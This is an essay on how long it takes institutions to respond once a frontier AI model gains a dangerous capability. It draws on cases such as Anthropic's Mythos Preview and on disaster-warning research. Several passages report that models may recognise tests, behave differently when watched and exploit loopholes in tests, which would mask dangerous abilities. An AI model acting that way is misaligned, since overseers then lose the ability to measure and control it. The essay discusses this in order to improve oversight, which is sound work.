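# The delay between a new AI capability and the institutional response, and how to shorten it

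## Dangerous AI capabilities and what a warning system does

An early warning system detects a danger and alerts people while they can still protect themselves. Governments run such systems for storms, floods, tsunamis and epidemics. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem, because a new AI model can turn out to have an ability that makes serious harm easier, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. It takes time for someone to notice the ability, for people in authority to hear of it, and for protection to be put in place. The response lag is the time from when someone could first have detected the danger to when protection is in place.

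A case from 2026 illustrates the delay. On 24 February the American AI company Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in testing the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help, and that Anthropic decided against a general release. It announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Some outsiders already knew about the model by then. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions partners that had used it for several weeks and discussions with US officials. Most of the organisations that run the affected software were not among these outsiders. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 99% of the flaws the model had found still had no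 fix on the day of the announcement.

An attacker needs to find a flaw in the code and then exploit it, and these are separate skills. Exploiting a flaw means working out exactly which input turns it into a crash or a break-in. The research group Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws. The evidence that the model is dangerous therefore does not rest only on the developer's word.

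### Frontier models, evaluations and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write prose, program computers and answer questions in chemistry, whereas a narrow system might only play chess. A developer trains the model on a very large body of data and then refines it, rather than programming each ability individually, and some abilities arise unexpectedly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, that such abilities are hard to predict even for someone who knows every detail of the training. For example, Carlini and colleagues did not train Mythos Preview specifically to exploit software; it gained that skill as its general coding and reasoning improved.

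The developer therefore has to run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified task. In cybersecurity, a common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must get past a system's defences and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Harder versions simulate a whole attack with many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute ran both kinds on Mythos Preview, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, records continued improvement on the exercises and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. Nobody can run the real task for biological weapons, so evaluators may instead measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a related laboratory problem with the model's help than without it.

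Success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have lacked the time, access or right tools to bring it out. Red-teaming, in which people search a model for weaknesses and dangerous uses, has the same limitation. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team finding nothing does not mean the risk is low. Tests also become less useful once several models score near the maximum, because the score no longer separates a dangerous model from a slightly less dangerous one.

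A developer's safety framework sets out in advance how it will respond to the results, by tying levels of ability to safeguards. This usually takes the form of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, has two levels. "High" covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it calls for safeguards. "Critical" covers models that could open unprecedented new routes, and it commits OpenAI to halting further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. Google's framework is the most similar to a weather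 service's practice, with "early warning evaluations" and alert thresholds. Where to set the levels is disputed.

The frameworks are the most detailed commitments that AI companies have made about dangerous abilities, but the companies mostly set the levels and judge the results themselves. There is no standard outside audit, and few outsiders have checked whether companies comply. The EU's AI Act now sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. Not every cautious decision comes from a framework. Anthropic states that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from its framework's requirements, although the decision resembles what an if-then commitment would produce.

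### Who can respond

Developers can respond first because they are the first to see the new capability. They can hold a model back, limit who uses it, or add filters that block dangerous requests. But they cannot repair other people's software, and holding back one model helps only until another company builds one that is equally capable.

The main civilian testing body in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*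 describes it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers its voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release.

The US center for AI safety is small for its job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials say it was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The lack of published research probably matters most for warning. The center may still alert other officials to what its tests find, but a hospital or a water company won't learn of the results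 unless someone passes them on. The center is still working, though, and NIST lists new guidance on incident readiness and a draft on measuring uplift, open for comment until February 2027.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. The news site The Decoder reports that it has also advised defenders jointly with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Makers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the office. These reports are useful, but they arrive after some harm has happened.

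Security agencies have more operational capacity. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how US agencies divide the work as of June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under an executive order issued that month. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, though it has lost about a third of its staff in a year.

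Other bodies are responsible for a single sector. The US Treasury, which looks after the security of the banking system, is to run a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators scan software for flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches go out first. Financial regulators can press the banks they supervise to install the patches. Six months before Horizon wrote, the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy. It acquired the role because the danger was in software. If the danger had been in biology, offices that handle disease outbreaks would have taken a leading role, and public health agencies, laboratories and hospitals would have been responsible for much of the defence.

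The last group is the people who put the defences in place. For software, these are the companies and volunteers who write and maintain it, and the banks, clinics and power companies that run it, which are protected by a patch only once it is installed. Anthropic could not fix the flaws alone, so it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

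### The four parts of a warning system

The United Nations' standard account divides an early warning system into four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring, communication, and the capacity to respond. *Early warning system*, a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), uses this division, as does the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

Knowledge of the risk covers both the hazard and what it could damage. For a river, it means flood records and a map of the houses on the flood plain. For a model that can break software, it means knowing which old, widely shared pieces of code support banks and power grids. Developers do part of this work through threat modelling, which maps how a given harm could come about. Bengio and colleagues still find a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging AI risks.

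Monitoring includes detection and forecasting. River gauges and seismometers monitor natural hazards, and capability evaluations monitor AI. Two questions from UNISDR's *Basics of early warning*, an older guide from the same UN office, are useful for assessing any monitoring system: do the monitors measure the right things, and does sound science support the forecasts? For storms, the answer to both is largely yes. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes forecasting technology as well established and places the difficulties elsewhere. AI evaluators are in a worse position because they have no theory for predicting what the next model will be able to do.

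Communication is the step at which the information reaches those at risk. UNDRR specifies that it should come from an official source and be authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable. Most countries have a national weather service whose warnings the public recognises, but in AI, the announcement about Mythos Preview came from the company that built the model.

The capacity to respond is what lets people act on a warning, such as shelters and open roads in a hurricane, or enough engineers to write and install software patches. Carlini and colleagues had human reviewers check the most serious flaws before sending them to maintainers, so as not to flood small teams with reports. That precaution shows that the model could find flaws faster than people could confirm and repair them, so better detection would only have added to the backlog.

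According to UNDRR, a warning system can fail if one part fails or if its parts are poorly coordinated. An excellent AI evaluation programme would protect nobody if the evaluators didn't share the results.

### Forecast, warning and order

A forecast is a statement about what a hazard will probably do and when, without instructions on how to respond. An example is "The storm has a 60% chance of reaching the coast by Friday."

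A warning is a message to people at risk that danger is coming, with advice on how to protect themselves. They are free to ignore it. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (National Academies, 2018) reviews decades of research indicating that people act sooner and more appropriately when a warning covers what to do, by when, which places are in danger, what the hazard is and what it could cause, and who is issuing the warning. Even then, people almost always delay before acting.

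An order is an instruction from a body with the authority to give one. A weather service can warn a town, but local authorities generally give the order to evacuate. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* notes that people comply more when the order comes from local authorities.

Developers and governments have issued each kind of message about AI. Anthropic made a forecast in April 2026 when it wrote that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, though it gave no date. The joint advice from the two British agencies was closer to a warning. The US government has also given orders. CISA can issue directives that oblige civilian agencies to speed up their defences, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. A developer that quietly holds back its own model takes a protective action,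 meaning a step that reduces the harm, without telling anyone outside that they should take one too.

### Hurricanes, tsunamis and epidemics as comparisons

The record of AI warnings is short, but researchers can time each step in decades of hurricanes, tsunamis and epidemics. It is reasonable to apply the method to a technology because WMO already counts disease outbreaks and technological accidents among the hazards that early warning can cover.

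The most useful difference between the three is how much notice they give. A hurricane usually gives days, long enough for forecasts to improve and a city to evacuate even if officials hesitate. A tsunami from an earthquake close to shore may give only minutes, which is too short for a meeting, so someone must decide beforehand what to do. An epidemic develops over weeks, but recognising it can take much of that time, and the outbreak grows while officials confer. An AI capability could give any amount of notice in this range. The six weeks of Mythos Preview resemble the epidemic. If thieves stole a model with the same skills, or a developer published one for anyone to download, defenders might have closer to the notice a tsunami gives.

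Many studies of warnings cover one hazard in one place, and a large share of the cases are American. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* raises doubts about how far their findings apply even from one country to another. Findings about which steps take the most time will probably apply to AI better than exact percentages will.

The main doubt about the comparison is that an AI model, unlike a storm, a wave or a virus, may react to being watched. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can behave differently in the two.

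## What counts as a capability crossing and when it can be detected

The natural starting point for timing the response to a dangerous ability is the capability crossing, the moment when a model first becomes able to do something that a stated threshold defines as dangerous. Nothing measures a model's abilities continuously. People discover them by testing the model or by chance while using it, so the recorded date of a crossing is usually the date of a test.

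The definition also has to specify which version of the model counts, what task it must do, how often it must succeed and what help it gets. "This model can break into a bank's software" might be true with a skilled operator, special tools and a week of computing, but false for a customer typing into a chat window. Without these conditions, two careful people can date the same crossing months apart.

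### Six moments

An ability exists in a model once some combination of instructions and tools would produce it, even if nobody has found that combination. Skilled testers later become able to draw it out, which researchers call elicitation. Then someone measures it and records the result. The developer declares it to its management, a government or the public. Deployment can mean release to staff, chosen partners or paying customers. The ability becomes widely available when the model goes on general sale, when rivals catch up, or when someone publishes or steals a copy of the model.

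A limited deployment sometimes comes before the public declaration of a capability. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it.

The measured delay can depend heavily on the chosen starting point. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI reported that it had spent the previous few days testing a new model called Astra. The tests had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the higher of its two danger levels. The same post announced tighter controls and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. The response therefore took less than a day measured from the conclusion, or a few days measured from the tests. But the pause implies that some staff had been working with Astra under weaker controls, and OpenAI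 gave no date for when the ability first appeared in training.

The gaps are wider for Anthropic's AI research threshold, which the company meets when AI help doubles the pace at which its models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's confidential data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for investors quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold.

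| Starting moment, 2026 | Date | Time until Anthropic's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The models had plausibly crossed, according to METR | 15 July | 118 days |
| Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold | 2 November | 8 days |
| METR publishes its review | 5 November | 5 days |
| Anthropic declares the threshold met | 10 November | none |

The 118 days are only a possible delay. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the July models had not crossed. If they are right, the declaration may even have come early.

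The response lag is best measured from the second moment, when skilled testers could first have elicited the ability. Nobody can observe the first moment, and starting at the measurement or the declaration would hide the detection delay and make a developer that tests late look faster than one that tests early.

### How the companies word their thresholds

The companies' lower thresholds for biology are similar. The lower threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's "High" level also concerns help for novices with known threats. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework puts more weight on whether the help adds to the expected harm at a severe scale.

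A model crosses Anthropic's higher biological threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would need if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. An outsider would struggle to check this, because nobody can stage such an attack and the 2023 baseline no longer exists. The evidence is therefore indirect. Anthropic reports that in trials with Mythos Preview, no participant using the model produced a plan without critical flaws, while experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios.

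The frameworks differ most on cyber. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Google DeepMind also has a cyber level. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, although Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber skills. The same model could therefore cross a cyber threshold under OpenAI's framework but not under Anthropic's. OpenAI's threshold is probably the easiest of all these to verify, because an independent tester with access to the model could choose the systems and count the working exploits, though someone would still have to decide how many is "many".

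Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If more computing and better methods together normally improve models by a factor of 9 a year, a doubled pace would improve them by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without much AI help and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models.

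OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, but its Critical level is far higher than Anthropic's threshold. A doubling of the pace would count at Anthropic, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires roughly a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation in May. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes a level for models that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

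Anthropic's threshold is hard to verify even with precise numbers. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report, and the measurement is surely not accurate enough to distinguish that from 2. Most of the data is also inside the company. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the threshold. The requirement therefore depends on the very judgment an outsider would want to check. However, METR did its review without waiting for that judgment, and the trust that oversees Anthropic can request a review at any time.

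### Hard cases

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer show that the model was unable to give dangerous help. It had not established that the model could give such help. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied at the time, allowed a model to be released with ordinary safeguards only if Anthropic could show that it was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies also released models with extra safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

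Nobody knows whether that was a crossing by the strict definition, and probably nobody will find out. Almost a year later, in the documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident about whether a model passes the lower biological threshold. It added that it may analyse a crossing in less detail once the safeguards are in place. That is a reasonable use of staff time, but it means that after a precautionary response, nobody may establish the crossing date needed to study delays. The practical substitute is the day the developer could no longer rule the ability out, which is imperfect because it depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model.

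A model that is never released can also cross a capability threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats developing a dangerous model and releasing it as separate problems. Training may take 10,000 chips or more, but a copy can run on a few, and the owner may be unable to prove that every copy has been deleted. A model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous without any customers, because the company can use it for its own work. Outsiders can sometimes examine such models. The pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

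Anthropic's policy only partly covers internal models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks than earlier ones, but only for risks from automated research or from the model acting against its developers' intentions. A new cyber ability would not trigger this requirement. The 30 days also start only when the company makes its determination, regardless of how long the model has had the ability.

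The third case is an ability that appears only with better tools or more computing. Developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, for example by letting a model do more computing while it works on an answer. A model that has not changed since its release can therefore cross a threshold because someone wrote better software around it or paid for a longer run. It makes more sense to say that the model, its tools and its budget cross together, and to date the crossing from when a competent team with a stated budget could have produced the ability. A developer then has to test again when the tools improve. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview went some way towards finding what a competent team could produce. The testers used a version without safeguards, gave it tools, rewrote their instructions after failures and reported the highest score from several versions, but they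 could not test it with tools that nobody had built yet.

### What delays detection

Some tests come late because they are slow, and others because they are infrequent. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and human-participant trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot of the model because these take longer than automated tests. It compared the two versions' automated scores to check that they had similar abilities. Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 it lengthened its regular testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. If an ability appears at a random point in a six-month interval, the next test comes three months later on average. Outside checks take longer still, and METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the date the verdict covered.

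Weak elicitation makes a test miss an ability the model has. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. It still had this problem in April 2026, when it reported that oversights found late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

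Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the top score. Mythos Preview scored near the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely on performance trends, which are noisy and reflect past performance, and on the opinions of staff who used the model. METR has the same difficulty. In November, its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than its old ones, and some that a computer cannot mark. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. So the models still have clear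 weaknesses, but finding them now takes expert judgement, which is slower to collect than an automatic score and easier to dispute.

The AI research threshold has its own delay, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind the new models is finished. Anthropic told investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

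A dangerous ability can look absent when a model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release for this reason and because models exploit loopholes in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Test recognition mainly weakens results that suggest an ability is absent, since a model that succeeds at a dangerous task has still shown the ability.

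Secrecy delays detection by everyone outside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate worry if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusions and without most of the grounds for them. Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report for February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Even a declaration can be hard to notice. Zinner found no announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

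### Are the thresholds too vague to anchor a warning?

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet its AI research threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same policy alongside METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify which tests will decide a crossing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that OpenAI's framework does not specify them either.

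Vague wording also leaves room for convenient readings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the line or ignore the event. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that falls short of the line, so in his view the written threshold matters less than the company's judgement. A deeper objection is that capability has no natural unit. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, argues that benchmark scores can rank models without measuring how much better one is than another, so a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in what the model can do.

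Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that storm categories are conventions too. A Category 3 hurricane begins at sustained winds of 111 miles per hour, though winds of 110 are about as dangerous to a roof. The threshold is still useful because forecasters and officials can agree in advance on what it means.

Critics called AI thresholds vague, not arbitrary, so the comparison with the hurricane scale does not answer them. The hurricane scale uses a physical quantity, a fixed averaging time and measurements by independent observers. Anthropic's biological thresholds have none of these advantages. OpenAI's cyber threshold could have most of them if it specified a list of target systems, a required number of working exploits, a computing budget and an independent tester. Such a threshold would miss some dangers and catch some harmless models, which is tolerable if its purpose is to start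 preparations. Anthropic's policy already allows that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible for AI research.

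## The parts of a response lag

Knowing that a response took six weeks does not tell a government or a company which step to speed up. Two American disaster researchers, John Sorensen and Dennis Mileti, worked for decades on timing the separate steps of a warning. Sorensen (2015), in *Modeling Emergency Warning Systems for Disaster Reduction*, describes three stages that come before the protective action itself: officials decide to issue a warning, the warning reaches the people at risk, and those people begin to protect themselves. With detection at the start and the protective action at the end, the response lag has five parts:

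- Detection delay is the time between the hazard becoming detectable and someone detecting it.
- Issuance delay is the time officials take to decide on a warning after they learn of the threat.
- Dissemination delay is the time between that decision and the warning reaching those who must act.
- Initiation delay is the time people or organisations take to start acting once they have the warning.
- Implementation time is how long the action itself takes, such as driving out of a flood plain.

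Time also passes between detection and issuance. Mileti and Peek (2000) explain that staff at a nuclear power plant must recognise that something is abnormal, judge whether it threatens the public, and then work out whom to notify. Officials can't start deciding until someone tells them, so the total lag must include the time this handover takes.

A response succeeds if the total is smaller than the time between the hazard becoming detectable and its arrival:

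detection delay + handover + issuance delay + dissemination delay + initiation delay + implementation time < time from detectable to arrival

Suppose a flood is detectable ten hours before it reaches a town. Forecasters take three hours to spot it and phone the mayor at once. She takes two hours to decide to evacuate, the warning takes an hour to spread, and residents take an hour to pack and two to drive out. That makes nine hours, so everyone gets out with an hour to spare. If the mayor takes four hours to decide, the total is eleven and the flood catches people on the road, even though no other step took longer. The lead time after her decision has fallen from five hours to three, but spreading the warning, packing and driving out still take four.

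The steps can overlap. *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018), a study of a dam emergency in California, notes that some people leave before any official warning because they have followed the news or seen others go. For them, adding up the time each step takes overstates the lag.

### Why averages mislead

If a response takes two hours half of the time and ten hours the other half, the average is six hours. With seven hours' notice, the response would still come three hours late half of the time. A planner needs to know how often the lag is shorter than the notice, which depends on the whole distribution of lags.

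Real decision times vary a lot. *Evaluating Protective Actions for Chemical Agent Emergencies* (Rogers, Watson and colleagues, 1990) collected them from about a dozen chemical emergencies as part of a study for the US Army. Officials took no more than 15 to 20 minutes to decide to warn the public in about half of the cases, and no more than about 30 minutes in two-thirds. After a Titan rocket exploded near Lompoc, California, officials never warned the public because they were unsure what the threat was, so an average decision time would leave that case out.

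How much the slowest matter depends on the kind of protection. A household that evacuates is safe whatever its neighbours do, so the share of people who get out in time is a fair measure of success. Computer networks are less forgiving, since an attacker may need only one unpatched machine to get in. If 50 organisations must all install a patch, and each has a 95% chance of doing so in time, the chance that all of them manage it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8%. (This assumes that one organisation's delay has no bearing on another's.)

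### How long officials take to order hurricane evacuations

In the United States, the National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane watch, then a hurricane warning as the danger becomes more certain. Local officials decide separately when to tell residents to evacuate. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* (Lehman, Lindell and colleagues, 2020) used post-storm assessments to measure how long officials took to decide.

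The times ranged over 85 hours, though the vast majority fell within a 40-hour window. Nearly 30% of jurisdictions told people to evacuate before the center issued its hurricane warning, about two-thirds did so in the 25 hours after it, and only 5% waited longer. Coastal counties acted significantly earlier than inland ones.

The pattern also differs from that of sudden hazards, where the largest share of officials decide almost at once and the rest trail behind. The hurricane decisions follow an S-shaped curve, in which a few officials decide early, most in the middle and a few late. Lehman and colleagues found three noticeably different curves for three types of storm track, defined by whether the storm ran parallel or perpendicular to the coast and whether it moved straight or meandered. They leave the reasons for the officials' timing to future research. One plausible reason is that officials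 with days to spare wait for a better forecast, which is sensible until less time remains than the evacuation needs.

A detailed plan does not guarantee a quick decision. Lee County, Florida, may have waited too long to order an evacuation before Hurricane Ian. Planetizen's *Hurricane Ian* relays a New York Times report that the county delayed the order by a day because of modelling of the storm's path. The Times said the delay apparently violated the county's own evacuation strategy and might have contributed to the deaths there.

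### How a warning spreads

Some people hear a warning from a siren, a phone alert or the television, and others hear it from a neighbour. Rogers and colleagues, a team that included Sorensen, describe both routes in one equation:

dn/dt = k[a₁(N − n)] + (1 − k)[a₂n(N − n)]

Here n is the proportion of the population that has had the warning, and dn/dt is the rate at which that proportion grows. N is the proportion that needs the warning, so N − n is the proportion still unwarned. k is the proportion of people who understand the alert as soon as they receive it, and 1 − k is the proportion who need to hear more from someone else. a₁ and a₂ measure how efficiently the broadcast and word of mouth work.

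The first term is the broadcast. It is largest at the start, when nobody has heard the warning, and shrinks as fewer people are left to warn. The second term is word of mouth. It contains n because only people who know about the danger can tell others, so it starts at zero, grows as more people hear, and shrinks again when few are left to tell.

For example, in a town of 1,000 people who all need the warning, N = 1. Let k = 0.5, a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.8 for each ten-minute step. In the first step, the broadcast reaches 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, or 200 people, and word of mouth reaches no one. In the second step, the broadcast reaches 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 160 people, and word of mouth reaches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064, or 64 people.

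| Minutes since the warning began | Newly warned by broadcast | Newly warned by word of mouth | Total warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 20 | 160 | 64 | 424 |
| 30 | 115 | 98 | 637 |
| 40 | 73 | 93 | 802 |
| 50 | 40 | 64 | 905 |
| 60 | 19 | 34 | 958 |

Some totals differ by one because of rounding. Half of the town knows within about 25 minutes, but in the equation the number of unwarned people takes 110 minutes to fall below one. Without word of mouth, only 738 people would know after an hour.

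The values depend on the channel. Rogers and colleagues rate telephones as the most efficient broadcast, because most people answer a ringing phone and listen to the message. A siren depends much more on the second term, since people who hear it still must find out what it means. Television and radio have a low a₁ because most people aren't watching or listening at any given moment. *Diffusion of emergency warning*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory analysis, concludes that sirens combined with telephones or special alert radios work best when a hazard is very fast or very close, and that a single technology is adequate when there is as much as an hour to warn the public.

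Sorensen and Mileti use a later version of the equation that counts a person only once if the broadcast and a neighbour reach them in the same step. It treats overlapping channels the same way. If each channel independently reaches 30% of people, three channels together reach 66% (1 − 0.7³) and five reach 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Mileti and Sorensen (2015), in *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, advise sending the first message over at least five channels.

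There is little real data to check such curves against. In a companion paper to the hurricane study, Lindell, Lehman and colleagues (2021) describe the data on how long warnings take to spread as generally sparse, and extremely limited for hurricanes. An older review, Sorensen and Mileti's *Warning and evacuation* (1988), found that some people go unwarned when the lead time is under an hour, and that half of the public in the studies it covered heard the warning from friends and family.

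Simulations suggest that the speed of word of mouth depends heavily on the hazard. *Modeling of multi-hazard warning dissemination time distributions* (Siam, Lindell and Wang, 2024) simulates residents who hear warnings from officials or from each other. Word of mouth took 13 minutes to reach 90% of residents in a sudden hazard and 1,118 minutes (almost 19 hours) in a slow one. The official system warned 92% of residents within three hours in the sudden hazard and 73% in the slow one. The 13-minute figure looks optimistic because it depends on people believing the warning and passing it on. In one flood study that Siam and colleagues cite, only 22% of people told their neighbours.

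### The Oroville Dam evacuation, stage by stage

In early 2017, during northern California's wettest winter in nearly a century, erosion tore a large hole in the main spillway of the Oroville Dam, the concrete chute that releases water from the reservoir. The state's Department of Water Resources limited the flow down the chute and let the reservoir rise towards an emergency spillway that had never been used in the almost 50 years since the dam was built. Water began to run over it early on 11 February. Sorensen and Mileti interviewed the officials involved and surveyed 835 households to reconstruct what happened the next day, a Sunday.

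Detection came first. That morning geologists noticed that the water was eroding the hillside back towards the emergency spillway much faster than they had expected. By about 2:00 pm they were worried that the spillway could collapse, which could send a wave up to 30 feet high downstream. They estimated that the erosion would reach the spillway's base in two hours.

The handover took about an hour and a half. Managers at the top of the dam discussed when to declare an emergency and who had the power to do so. Photographs of the erosion reached the incident commander at about 3:00 pm. Some time later he asked whether the sheriff knew, unaware that the sheriff was standing behind him. The sheriff, Kory Honea of Butte County, thought the incident was nearly over and had stopped at the command post on his way home to thank the staff. If he had driven straight home, the handover would probably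 have taken longer.

Honea learned of the danger at around 3:30 pm, and a meeting began. A dam safety official estimated that the erosion was advancing 30 feet an hour and had about 30 feet to go. Honea asked whether anyone could give him a reason not to evacuate. Nobody did, and at 3:50 pm he decided to evacuate. He then worked with the department on a message, which went out to the public at 4:21 pm. He also phoned the sheriffs of the two counties downstream.

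| County | Officials learn of the threat | Decision to warn | First public message | Minutes to decide | Minutes from decision to message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butte | 3:30 pm | 3:50 pm | 4:21 pm | 20 | 31 |
| Yuba | 4:00 pm | 4:45 pm | 5:33 pm | 45 | 48 |
| Sutter | 5:00 pm | 5:50 pm | 6:03 pm | 50 | 13 |

These times are Sorensen and Mileti's best estimates. They count the minutes between the decision and the message as part of issuance, but it makes more sense to count those minutes as the start of dissemination, because the officials have already decided by then.

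Butte County took longer to send its message than to decide on it. It had no pre-written warnings, which probably added 15 to 20 minutes to the delay. It also had a flood map for a collapse of the whole dam but none for a failure of the emergency spillway, so officials had to estimate which areas to clear. None of the three counties had thresholds that linked a type of failure to a type of warning. Yuba County lost time because its system for sending messages over several channels failed. Sorensen and Mileti suggest that regular testing might have prevented such delays.

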